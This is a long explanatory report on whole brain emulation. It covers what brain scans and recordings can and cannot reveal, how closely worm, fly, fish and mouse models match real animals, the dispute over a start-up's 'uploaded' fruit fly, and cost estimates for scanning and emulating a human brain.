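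The dialogue's organiser offered a harder case, in which a mathematics olympiad medallist is uploaded on the way into the exam and the emulation cannot change its synapses. The organiser guessed that the emulation would still do well. The commenter had no firm view, but pointed out that the medallist had done most of the relevant learning in the months before. The example supports the claim that such an emulation could do a few hours' work in a field it knows, but not that it could do years of research.

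Some learning also depends on processes that the timescale argument leaves out. A worm can reset its preferred temperature by adjusting signalling inside a neuron, which takes several hours and requires the cell to make new protein. One commenter gave this as a reason to finish emulating the worm before attempting larger brains.

Davidad largely conceded the point about learning, replying that uploads made by any process he knew of "would probably be unable to learn or form memories". He had earlier compared such an upload to H.M., a patient who could not form new memories after brain surgery. That comparison may be too favourable, because H.M. could still learn new motor skills, unlike an emulation whose synapses never changed.

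Such an emulation may still be usable. Davidad mentions factored cognition, which means breaking hard thinking into short pieces and giving each to a mind that needn't remember the others. If that works, many forgetful copies could together do what one could not, though davidad was very unsure that it does. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an EA Forum post by a critic of the field, also allows that an emulation of electrical structure alone might be useful and fairly easy to make.

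### Why a scan cannot show how a brain changes

An emulation that learns needs update rules, which describe how neurons and synapses change with experience over seconds to weeks. These differ from the fast rules that determine how a neuron in its present state responds to its inputs.

Neuroscientists know the general form of the fast rules well, though they lack many of the numerical values. Models can include the brief weakening or strengthening of a synapse under repeated use by adding one to three variables per synapse. Longer-lasting changes in strength develop over minutes to hours, and neurons grow and prune connections over days or weeks.

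Some of these changes depend on events hours apart. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) gives an example in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. An animal that feels sick a few hours after tasting something new will learn to avoid it, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. In the insular cortex, a brain area involved in taste, a new flavour starts two molecular processes after 15 to 30 minutes. One ends after about three hours and the other after about eight, and until then they presumably keep the neurons ready to link the taste to nausea. A lab that assumed a neuron's behaviour depended only on the last few seconds of input could not explain how these neurons behave.

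A scan cannot reveal such a rule directly. In the roadmap's notation, a brain's next state is x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where f is the rule, I is the input and x(t) is the current state. A perfect scan would measure x(t), but finding f requires many pairs of earlier and later states. A lab that destroys a brain to measure x(t) cannot then measure x(t+1) in that brain.

Comparing different animals doesn't solve this. Worm connectomes cover several ages, but as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, so it is hard to tell whether a difference between a young worm and an old one comes from experience or was there from the start. The comparison is even harder in mouse cortex, because neurons do not correspond one to one between animals.

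Microscopes can follow some synapses in a living animal for days, but only in a small part of the brain and with a few labelled molecules. Labs can also stimulate neurons in a dish and destroy them at chosen times, though these neurons may not change as they would in a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues say no substantial datasets on such changes exist for the larval zebrafish.

An emulation may also tolerate less error in its update rules than in its fast ones. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, can stop people from forming new memories while leaving them able to hold a conversation. An emulation with slightly wrong chemistry might likewise seem normal for an hour and then fail to learn, so a short test would miss the fault.

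People may share most of their update rules and differ mainly in the state those rules have produced. If so, researchers could work out the rules from other tissue and would need only the state from the person being copied.

### What researchers can record

Researchers need recordings of living neurons to find the fast rules. Electrodes detect single spikes with millisecond precision, but a mouse experiment with several probes records only hundreds to a few thousand neurons at once. Calcium imaging records far more neurons. Researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when they fire and calcium enters them, then film the glow through a microscope. The glow changes too slowly to separate many of the spikes. Voltage imaging uses proteins that respond to a neuron's voltage, so it can show single spikes, but the signal is fainter.

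The table gives some of the most extensive recordings that Zanichelli and colleagues describe.

| Animal | Method | Neurons recorded at once | Frames per second | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | Calcium | About 150 of 300 | 1.7 | Moving freely, 16-minute sessions |
| Zebrafish larva | Calcium | Over 70,000 of about 100,000 | About 1 | Head fixed, two hours |
| Zebrafish larva | Voltage | 25,000 to 33,000 | Over 200 | Head fixed, one fish |
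| Fruit fly | Calcium | Whole brain, but not cell by cell | 28 | Air tubes surgically removed |
| Mouse | Calcium | Up to 1 million of 70 million | 2 | Head fixed, upper surface of the brain |
| Mouse | Voltage | Over 300 | 400 | Over 20 minutes |

No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at the same time. The fly and the fish have brains of similar size, but the fly's is harder to record because it contains air-filled tubes that scatter light and its cell bodies are only a few micrometres wide. In people, researchers can record single neurons only in clinical settings and from very small volumes of brain tissue.

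Most of these recordings also miss chemical signals. Biologists have made fluorescent sensors for dopamine, serotonin and some other neuromodulators, but these cover only a small fraction of the hundreds known.

### Cause and effect

Even a complete recording of neural activity wouldn't show which neuron drives which. Two neurons may fire together because one excites the other or because a third excites both. To find out, researchers use optogenetics, in which they give neurons light-sensitive proteins and then switch chosen cells on or off with light.

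Randi and colleagues (2023) systematically stimulated neurons in the head of the worm C. elegans and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not follow the paths expected from the connectome. Many of the fast effects depended on the release of dense-core vesicles, packets that typically carry neuropeptides, which suggests that neurons were influencing one another outside their synapses. This is probably the clearest evidence that a wiring diagram is not enough, because it comes from the animal with the most thoroughly mapped nervous system.

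Haspel and colleagues proposed in 2023 to work out the input and output of every worm neuron by such experiments, which they expected to take thousands of hours. A fly has far too many neurons for the same approach, since they form about 20 billion ordered pairs. Only about 0.01% of those pairs share a synapse, so Pospisil and colleagues (2024) suggest testing just these two million or so to build an "effectome", a map of how strongly neurons affect one another. This would be enough only if neurons without a synapse between them hardly affect each other, which Randi's team found is not generally true in the worm. An effectome made this way could leave out much of the effect of neuromodulators.

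### Can structure reveal function?

Mapping is likely to stay well ahead of recording in large brains. A lab can take as long as it likes to image a dead brain, but recording requires a brain that is alive and mostly intact, and its tissue scatters light. Two-photon microscopes, which use infrared light to see deeper, reach only 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres into a mouse's brain, and human cortex alone is several times that thick. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect single-cell recordings of mammals to remain partial for the foreseeable future. They want researchers to learn how structure determines function in small animals, where both can be measured, and then apply the result to larger brains.

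The larval zebrafish is a good candidate. After the two-hour calcium recording in the table, researchers imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope, so they can compare its activity with its wiring once they finish the connectome.

Researchers have already recovered some function from wiring in the fly. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled part of the fly's visual system from its known connections, using gene activity data to infer which synapses excite and which inhibit. They did not know the neurons' electrical properties or the strength of any synapse, so they gave each cell type adjustable values and trained the whole network to detect motion in film clips. Individual model neurons came to respond much as the real ones do, for instance by preferring movement in a particular direction. The result depended heavily on having the right connections and correctly identifying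 which ones excite and which inhibit.

Shiu and colleagues (2024) modeled the whole fly brain using little information beyond its wiring. They used predictions of each neuron's neurotransmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits, then gave every synapse the same basic strength. They fitted only that number, using known responses to sugar. The model predicted much of what two well-studied circuits do, although it left out gap junctions and most neuromodulation.

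These results suggest that connections and their signs carry a lot of information about quick, inborn responses in the fly, but they offer much less evidence about memory. Lappalainen's team also had to know what the circuit was for before they could train a model of it. Ila Fiete of MIT told the McGovern Institute that the challenge will be to do the same for a whole brain, since nobody knows exactly what most of its circuits do.

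### Does emulation require reverse engineering?

Sandberg and Bostrom thought that emulating a brain mostly does not require understanding how it works as a whole, provided that researchers have good enough data on its parts and the rules they follow. Robin Hanson argues in *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Byrnes quotes, that brains evolved to process signals reliably, so the physical variables that carry signals should be fairly isolated from everything else in a cell. This is true of eyes and ears, and engineers have already built useful artificial versions of both. On this view, understanding how each brain cell handles signals is enough to emulate the whole brain.

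Byrnes thinks researchers will first have to work out what the brain's circuits are for. He expects the resulting program to look more like ordinary machine-learning code than like Hanson's version, a vast list of neurons, each with its properties and connections. It would have recognisable learning algorithms and variables such as "prediction error", and the scan would supply the values that one person's life had produced.

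His first example is the release of milk. While young animals suckle, neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and send a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood. A program that reproduces this pattern is easy to write. Explaining the pattern from the properties of the cells took decades, although the cells are unusually easy to study and the researchers knew exactly what they wanted to explain. In their 2008 model, dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, release two substances that spread through the surrounding fluid.

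Byrnes also expects the brain to have more odd components than would suit the roadmap's approach. In the thalamus, for instance, some synapses join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three uses a dendrite as its output. Many receptors set off chains of reactions that can alter almost anything in the cell, including its update rules and which genes are active, over almost any length of time. Bottom-up emulation might require characterising as many odd components as there are circuits to understand. Byrnes puts the number of circuits at no more than hundreds or low thousands, because only about 20,000 genes have to specify the whole body, including the brain.

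Both sides cite the same small circuit, the network of about thirty neurons that controls a crustacean's stomach. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom named it as one of the few systems whose models were not far simpler than the real thing. Byrnes quotes the book *The Idea of the Brain* for the claim that decades of recording and modelling have not fully explained how the circuit works, though he adds that he has not checked the passage.

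Byrnes's best point is that when an emulated brain region behaves differently from the real one, researchers who don't know what the region does can't tell which of the many details left out of the model was important. Sandberg similarly worries that a project could end up adjusting parameters endlessly, and that a bad model with enough parameters would fit the data well.

Davidad proposes practising on organoids, small clumps of human brain cells grown in a lab. Researchers could record every cell in a thin organoid, scan it and check whether a model made from the scan reproduces the activity. This would test whether they had measured the right things, even if nobody understood how the tissue works. But an organoid does nothing that resembles remembering a face or solving a problem, so a model might pass the test and still lack something essential to thought.

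A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested avoiding the problem by filming a mouse in great detail and training a neural network to make a digital mouse behave the same way. Davidad had already objected to a related idea, training a network to imitate recorded brain activity, because the network might fail in situations unlike its training data. In this field's terms, the digital mouse would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

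The evidence favours Byrnes in the short run, because people building bottom-up models keep finding mechanisms they hadn't thought to measure. It doesn't show that the roadmap's approach would fail with complete molecular data, which no one has had. The failure to emulate the worm isn't decisive either. In a comment on his post, Byrnes notes that davidad, who worked on the problem, is still hopeful about human uploads.

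Both sides want to start by mapping a human connectome with as much extra data as possible. Byrnes would then work out how the brain functions and go back to measure whatever the scan had missed. Those later measurements may be impossible on the scanned brain, since the scan destroys the tissue.

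## How well do today's brain models behave like the animals they copy?

No model reproduces the full behaviour of any animal, even a worm. The best ones reproduce a few movements and reflexes, and some fly models have correctly predicted what particular neurons do. But modellers always have to add something to the wiring. The more of a model they fit or write by hand, the less a lifelike result proves about the wiring.

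### The worm

BAAIWorm, published in December 2024, is one of the most detailed attempts to join a worm's brain to a body. *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, from the National Biomedical Imaging Center, describes its design. Each neuron has several compartments, and the neurons connect through both chemical synapses and gap junctions. The body consists of 3,341 small tetrahedra, has 96 muscles, and moves through a simulated fluid. A gradient of food concentration drives the sensory neurons, the network drives the muscles, and the movement changes what the worm senses next. The model worm moves in a lifelike way, and its movement changes when its builders alter the synapses.

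*An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* models 136 neurons, which earlier studies had linked to sensing and movement, although the center describes the network as the worm's entire 302-neuron nervous system. The builders first assembled the cells and connections from published data, which gave them the right structure but no realistic activity. They then used optimisation to set how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits. A model that matches the data its builders fitted it to may still work differently from the worm.

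Researchers have had a connectome of the worm *C. elegans* for decades but have not produced an emulation, in large part because nobody has measured the strength and sign of most of its connections. Many different combinations of values can produce the same recorded activity, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that passive recordings often can't show which combination is right. Randi, Sharma and colleagues also found in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023) that signals spread in ways the wiring does not predict.

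In a recent study of how worms turn, Kramer, Wan and Pugliese found that neurons fire in a set order. Some respond to where attractive and unpleasant smells are, some signal the direction of the turn before it happens, and some drive the movement. The neuromodulator tyramine coordinates the sequence, so a model with all these neurons correctly connected could still turn badly if it left out tyramine.

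The effort has also been small. *OpenWorm*, a 2018 overview of an open-source project to simulate the whole worm, describes how contributors connected a simulator of the worm's body to a framework for modelling its neurons. The simulation was still unfinished in 2026.

### The fly brain as a circuit

Fly modellers have done better with much simpler neurons. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire connectome, all with the same equations:

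τₘ dv/dt = v₀ − v + g

τₛ dg/dt = −g

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is the input it has recently received. When an excitatory neuron fires, it raises g in each neuron it contacts by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, and an inhibitory neuron lowers g by the same amount. The input fades with a time constant τₛ of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage returns to rest with a time constant τₘ of 20 milliseconds. A neuron fires and resets when its voltage passes −45 millivolts. A single burst of input must therefore arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses at once to make a resting neuron fire.

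To test the model on feeding, the team activated its taste neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire, and activating bitter-sensing neurons at the same time suppressed it, as in real flies. The model also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons, which earlier work had linked to attraction, would inhibit feeding. The team confirmed this by activating those neurons with light in living flies.

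For grooming, the team studied two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae. Both connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The synapse counts suggest that both groups would activate it, but the model predicted that only the first would do so strongly, and recordings confirmed this. In the model, the second group also excites inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect.

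Experiments agreed with 91% of the 164 predictions that the team could check. That figure makes the model look slightly better than it is, because it includes a screen of 106 cell types in which the model predicted whether activating each type would extend the proboscis. The model was right about 101 of them, but only 14 types had any effect, so answering "no effect" every time would have been right 87% of the time. More impressively, 10 of the 11 types that the model predicted would extend the proboscis did so. Without the screen, agreement falls to 84%.

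These results depend on the wiring. When the team shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations, compared with every simulation of the real connectome. Neurons in the model are silent until stimulated, so inhibiting them does nothing, and the model missed a cell type that probably works by releasing other neurons from inhibition. It also missed one that seems to depend on neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues do not trust the model's absolute firing rates and interpret only broad differences between conditions.

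Srinivas Turaga's group at Janelia and Jakob Macke's at Tübingen built the visual system model that learned to detect motion. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with only 734 values to fit instead of more than a million (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024, *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*). The team trained 50 versions without using any neural recordings, then compared them with recordings from 26 earlier studies.

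Taken together, the ten versions that were best at detecting motion correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to increases or decreases in light. They also identified the fly's well-known motion-detecting cells. Versions with the right wiring but random values for everything else still got the light responses right, but did poorly on the direction of motion. Versions built only from which cell types connect, without detailed connections between individual cells, predicted activity poorly.

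Other recordings are less encouraging. Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin of Stanford found that connectome-based models often predict whether a cell prefers light or dark but miss finer details, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*. For example, many models assume that a large neuron responds to a large part of the visual field, which wasn't true in the flies. Clandinin compares the models to a pointillist painting, which gives a fair picture from a distance but not dot by dot.

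### Fish, mice and a human-sized network

In the larval zebrafish, modellers can check their predictions against most of the brain at once. ZAPBench, a benchmark that Google Research and its partners released in 2025, uses a two-hour calcium recording of a single larva. A model receives a stretch of the recording and forecasts what every neuron does over roughly the next half minute. Researchers score it on stretches it has not seen. Zanichelli and colleagues count such benchmarks as the field's first standardised ones. The benchmarks' designers intend models to use the connectome as well as past activity, but no one can measure how much the wiring improves the forecasts until the connectome of the ZAPBench larva is finished.

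A model could forecast the recording well without being an emulation. It is too slow to show single spikes, and a network that works nothing like a fish's brain could learn the patterns in the recording.

Models of mouse cortex show the same difference between copying a brain's parts and matching its output. In 2020 the Allen Institute built a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex, using about 230,000 simulated neurons. Its builders chose the connections at random, with probabilities that depend on cell type and distance, then adjusted them until the model's firing resembled recordings. In 2025 the institute and Japanese partners ran a model of the whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons, on the Fugaku supercomputer. Neither model copies the wiring of a particular mouse.

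The MICrONS team instead trained a neural network on recordings from the visual cortex of several mice. The network predicts how real neurons will respond to videos that weren't in its training data, and it can do so for a new mouse after a little extra training. This may be the most useful model of the mouse visual cortex so far, but it is a simulation rather than an emulation because its internal parts do not correspond to the mouse's neurons.

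The largest simulation, run in 2024 by Jianfeng Feng's group at Fudan University in Shanghai, had 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain. It took about two minutes to simulate one second of brain activity. Because the group had no human connectome to work from, it used MRI scans, which show roughly how strongly regions of the brain connect, and filled in the individual synapses statistically. The network had about 48 trillion synapses, less than half as many as a real brain. The group then tuned the model until its simulated blood-flow signals matched those of a resting person in a scanner.

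Each point in such a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, so an enormous number of different networks would match the scan equally well. The model therefore cannot contain the person's memories or skills. It has enough neurons for a minimal brain emulation but lacks the accurate connectome that one also requires. The run does show that computers can handle that many units, so Zanichelli and colleagues class such runs as feasibility studies.

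### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up that wants to emulate human brains, released a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks around a sandpit, stops to clean its antennae and eats slices of banana, while a cloud of flickering dots shows activity in its brain. Millions of people saw the announcement by Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique of the claims, quotes him as saying "We've uploaded a fruit fly".

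The company explained its method a few days later in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team had combined parts that other researchers had mostly already published. The brain was Shiu's model, and Shiu himself now works at Eon. The body was NeuroMechFly, a physical simulation with 87 joints based on X-ray scans of a real fly. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes information between them:

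1. Events in the virtual world, such as touching sugar or gathering dust, activate the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads.
3. The program reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into instructions such as "go forward", "turn left" or "groom".
4. Controllers in the body model carry out the instruction, which changes what the fly senses.

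The controllers, which had learned to walk by imitating real flies, replaced the roughly 15,000 neurons of the nerve cord. The team also chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. It fed the output of Lappalainen's visual model into the brain, but Eon Systems calls the resulting activity "decorative" because it had little effect on what the simulated fly did.

Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that a body like this can hide almost any fault in the brain. Carboncopies is a non-profit that promotes brain emulation research, so it does not oppose Eon's aims in general. If the body can already walk and groom on its own, a noisy or badly timed signal still produces a tidy step, and even a random number generator could look like a fly. The virtual world was also so simple that there may have been only one sensible action at each moment.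 *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* suggests that a three-line script would have produced much the same video: groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk.

The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports a similar finding from an experiment at the University of Washington. Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues attached a worm's connectome to a fly's body. They used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to teach an additional network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. Their method differed somewhat from Eon's, which relied on ready-made controllers and hand-chosen links, but the result showed that realistic walking is not evidence of a realistic brain if training can compensate for an unrealistic one.

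Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. By that standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, before it had a body. Shiu has said it is fair to call the result "not a full blown copy of a fly" and would prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model". The critics are right to object to the word "uploaded", but Carboncopies' comparison with a random generator is fair only for the video. The brain model had already passed many tests before Eon used it. The video adds no further evidence that the model works.

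### The control that the video lacked

To test what the wiring contributes, researchers can scramble it and leave everything else unchanged. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues did this in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026). They built a network of 172,433 neurons from the Harvard and Princeton map, which includes the nerve cord, and used Shiu's equations and values without refitting them.

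The team began with 15 pathways whose function biologists already know, and wrote down what would count as success before running each test. Seven pathways passed. Four passed only in part, or only after the team added something, such as background activity or a gap junction missing from the connectome. The other four failed. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2% of the input synapses of the neuron it was supposed to activate.

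They then put the network into NeuroMechFly and released the simulated fly in nine arenas with 32 odour sources, many of them behind walls. Over 20 runs in each arena, the fly reached 95% of the sources. With a rewired network, in which each neuron kept its number of connections and their signs but had different partners, it reached 18%.

This is much better evidence than Eon's video, but a hand-written rule still steered the fly. The rule compares the odour on the left and right, then multiplies the difference by one number from the brain model, the balance between neurons that favour approach and neurons that favour avoidance. In a smaller arena, the team removed the mushroom body, a region that insects use to learn about smells, and the fly found no food. When the team then fixed that one number close to its normal value, the fly found all the food again, with the region still missing.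 The real wiring produces a strong signal to approach, but as Minnick and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment doesn't show that it works out where to go.

Training a model makes it harder to judge how much of its behavior comes from the wiring. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the fly connectome as the layout of a neural network and trained it by reinforcement learning to move a virtual fly. It needed less training than networks with other layouts, which suggests that the fly's wiring is well suited to controlling movement. The experiment did not test whether the wiring would have produced those movements without training.

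The same caution applies to video games. Google and its partners released the finished male fly map in early September 2026, and within days programmers were showing it "being trained to play" *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Flies have no inborn response to a games controller, so the programmers have to decide how the picture reaches the sensory neurons and which neurons press the buttons, and training has to supply the skill. Neural networks with no biological wiring learned to play such games years ago, so to credit the fly's wiring, the programmers would have to show that its connectome learns faster or plays better than a scrambled one with the same training.

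### What a fair test would require

Researchers have no agreed standard for judging emulations, which Zanichelli and colleagues list among the field's main problems. Carboncopies is developing a "Brain Emulation Challenge" to fill the gap, and Eon is drafting its own framework for grading fidelity.

Any such standard should start by comparing the model with neural activity that the modellers did not use to fit it. Since brains are noisy, a fair target is for the model to match a recording of the animal about as closely as two recordings of that animal match each other. Carboncopies wants the comparison to include periods when the animal isn't doing a task, and known internal patterns such as the fly's compass, a group of neurons whose activity tracks the direction the fly is facing.

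A model can match normal activity for the wrong reasons, so testers would also have to silence or stimulate the same neurons in the model and the animal and compare the effects, as Shiu's team did for feeding and grooming. Testing with drugs would also be useful, because a model that left out one signalling pathway could work well until something depended on that pathway. In the comments on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, one reader argued that large brains probably tolerate many small errors, as artificial neural networks do. Another replied that random errors may cancel out but systematic ones don't, and that about a microgram of LSD in a human brain is enough to change how the whole brain behaves.

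Tests of behaviour should place an emulation in unfamiliar situations with several reasonable options, so that a simple script would fail. They should also compare the emulation with a rewired connectome, a random network and a short script, each given the same body and the same amount of training. The emulation should do clearly better than all of them.

Learning is harder, and Minnick's team has made one of the few attempts to reproduce it in a model of a whole nervous system. They added a rule, taken from experiments on living flies, that weakens certain synapses in the mushroom body when a punishment signal arrives. After training with an odour, none of the 20 virtual flies approached it, though all had before. But flies punished without the odour avoided it just as much, and without that comparison the model would have seemed to learn correctly. About two thirds of the mushroom body's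 main cells were firing all the time, whereas in a real fly 5 to 10% respond to a given smell. The virtual flies learned to link the odour with the punishment only after the team cut the strength of one class of synapses to 15%.

Finally, an emulation of a particular animal should resemble that animal more than it resembles others of its species. Testers could extend Sandberg and Bostrom's trained-animal test by training several animals differently, scanning them all, and asking someone who doesn't know which is which to match each emulation to its original. This test wouldn't work on existing fly models. The visual model repeats one standard pattern of wiring across the whole eye. Shiu's model comes from a single fly, but the team had to check it against other flies, so even a perfect score would have shown only that it behaves like a fly, not that it behaves like the fly that was scanned.

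## What would it cost to scan a human brain and run the emulation?

Estimates for scanning one human brain run from about $3 billion to several hundred billion dollars, with a few assumptions accounting for most of the range. Running the emulation would cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour on current chips. Both costs depend on how much biological detail an emulation needs, which is still unclear from the worm and fly models.

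### The price per neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, and that recent work on larval zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. Both figures cover everything from preparing the tissue to proofreading. To map the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain for $1 billion, researchers would have to reduce the cost to about $14 per neuron. Mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain for $100 billion would have to cost $1.16 per neuron. Schons notes in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that a $1 billion human connectome would require about one cent per neuron.

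On the trend that Zanichelli and colleagues plot, the cost per neuron falls to about $1 by 2030, which would bring a human connectome just within $100 billion. But the trend is based on worms, flies and fish, and mammalian neurons are much more expensive to trace. Proofreading just the local branches of one large neuron in mouse cortex takes about 40 hours, or $400 at the $10 an hour that outsourced proofreaders earn. Split among 86 billion human neurons, $100 billion is $1.16 each, which pays for seven minutes of that work. The average human neuron should be easier to proofread than the large mouse neuron, because about 69 billion of the 86 billion are in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, so they must be small. Even so, a human connectome can't be made for $100 billion unless software does nearly all the proofreading.

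The cost of imaging a brain depends on its volume. E11 Bio (2024), adapting a Wellcome Trust report, estimates that electron microscopy of a whole mouse brain would cost $300 million over five years. Aligning and segmenting the images would add $800 million, and proofreading would add $7 billion to $21 billion. Proofreading would therefore be 86 to 95% of the total, so E11 Bio's claim of "more than 95%" holds only at the very top of the range. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. If imaging costs grew in proportion, electron microscopy of a human brain would cost about $720 billion, excluding alignment, segmentation and proofreading.

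*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, gives a lower estimate for electron microscopy, roughly $100 billion. It starts from a hypothetical scan of a mouse brain but describes it as real, saying that twenty microscopes "took roughly four years". Zanichelli and colleagues gave those numbers to illustrate what twenty of the fastest machines could do if they ran without a break. Their imaging rate is realistic, and it implies about 190,000 microscope-years for a human brain. To reach $100 billion, the memo also assumes that a buyer of tens of thousands of machines could run them much more cheaply than the Wellcome Trust expected for a mouse.

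### Counting microscopes

Expansion microscopy should be cheaper because it uses light microscopes. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, davidad worked out the cost for a human brain in a few lines:

1. The human central nervous system has a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres.
2. Expansion stretches it elevenfold in each direction, which multiplies the volume by 11³ = 1,331 and gives about 1.9 cubic metres of gel.
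3. A light-sheet microscope, which illuminates one thin plane of the sample at a time, covers about 10,000 cubic micrometres a second, or 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres.
4. Imaging all the gel therefore takes 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds, or about six million microscope-years.
5. Finishing in ten years requires about 600,000 microscopes.
6. At $200,000 each, they cost $120 billion.

Research, staff and running costs would be extra. At one microscope per square metre, the machines would fill a floor 780 metres on each side, about the size of Tesla's factory in Nevada. Another participant in the dialogue expected mass production to cut the price sharply. If each doubling of output lowers the unit cost by 20%, the saving depends on how many microscopes factories have already built, because $200,000 is the price of an existing product. If they had already built 5,000, for example, 600,000 more would take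 only about seven doublings, and the last ones would still cost a fifth of today's price. Counting 19 doublings from the first microscope would bring the cost down to 1.4% of that first one's, but this overstates the saving from today's price.

Davidad's X-ray estimate is far lower. Synchrotrons image at a resolution of about 300 nanometres, so the tissue would still have to be expanded to 1.9 cubic metres. They took about 600 seconds per cubic millimetre, and davidad assumed that further research would make them ten times faster. The scan would then take roughly 3,000 years on one beamline (a station where a synchrotron delivers its X-rays), or ten years on 300 of them. At $10 million each, the beamlines would cost $3 billion. Without the speed-up, the cost would be about $30 billion.

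The assumed speed no longer looks optimistic. Zanichelli and colleagues report that SYNAPSE, a group of synchrotrons in Asia and the Pacific, has imaged a cubic millimetre a minute, ten times the old rate. But its resolution is too coarse to show synapses, and it does not plan to go finer. Imaging expanded tissue with X-rays at this scale is still only a proposal. The $3 billion would pay for mapping the shapes of neurons with very few molecular labels, so it is enough only if researchers can infer a cell's receptors from its shape.

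The LessWrong memo has a third estimate, 16,000 light microscopes working for one year. It starts from LICONN, the expansion method that traced neurons in mouse cortex, which imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours on an ordinary microscope. At that rate, a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. ExA-SPIM, a faster light-sheet system, collects voxels 56 times as quickly, and combining the two would reduce this to 16,000. The microscopes would cost up to $250,000 each, or about $4 billion in total. The preparation would also employ 1,000 to 2,000 people.

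Davidad's plan needs almost 400 times as many microscope-years as the memo's because the memo assumes a microscope nearly a thousand times as fast. The memo also expands the tissue more, which leaves over twice as much gel to image, but the faster microscope more than makes up for this. Nobody has built that microscope. ExA-SPIM is fast because it collects coarse images, resolving about 250 nanometres in tissue expanded fourfold. In tissue expanded sixteenfold, as LICONN's was, the same optics would resolve about 60 nanometres, which is three times too coarse to match LICONN. The memo's estimate therefore needs finer optics at the same speed. Zanichelli and colleagues think fast optics could scale up LICONN, but they describe this as future work.

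The memo's appendix, which its author produced with help from Anthropic's Claude model, also contains two errors. It allows 6.5 hours to image each cubic millimetre, but the main text correctly gives that as the time for a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. Even the hypothetical fast microscope would need nearly five days for a full cubic millimetre, so the appendix's schedule for each block is too short. The appendix also makes each expanded block 16 centimetres wide, when one millimetre expanded sixteenfold is 1.6 centimetres, and this makes the laboratory a thousand times too large. Neither error affects the figure of 16,000 microscopes, which comes from the correct rate.

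Labelling more kinds of protein could change that number a lot. A microscope can distinguish four to six kinds in one pass. If an emulation needed twenty, the scan would take four or five passes, multiplying the imaging time and much of the cost. Labs usually expand sections only 50 to 70 micrometres thick, so a plan based on cubic-millimetre blocks may underestimate the handling required.

### Tracing, storage and learning rules

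Proofreading would cost far more than all of this imaging if it went at the pace of the work on the human cortex sample, where expert reviewers spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that pace, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or $3 trillion at $10 an hour. Complete neurons could take longer, because those in the sample were cut off at its edges.

The newest software, Google's PATHFINDER, proposes ways to join fragments and checks whether the result looks like a real neuron. It raised proofreading speed 84-fold on high-quality images. That speedup would cut the 300 billion hours to 3.6 billion, or $36 billion in wages. Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, a whole human brain would take about 18 billion hours and cost $180 billion. At the same rate, a mouse brain would cost about $75 million, which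 helps explain why Schons now considers a $100 million mouse connectome possible.

Schons expects the first human connectome to cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions, because the microscopes would already be in place. These figures assume that software does essentially all the proofreading. In the same essay, Schons optimistically puts the cost of the first complete human emulation at "tens of billions", which is less than the $100 billion for the connectome alone, but says the true cost could easily be ten times higher. The connectome figure seems safer to use because it is extrapolated directly from the cost of a mouse connectome.

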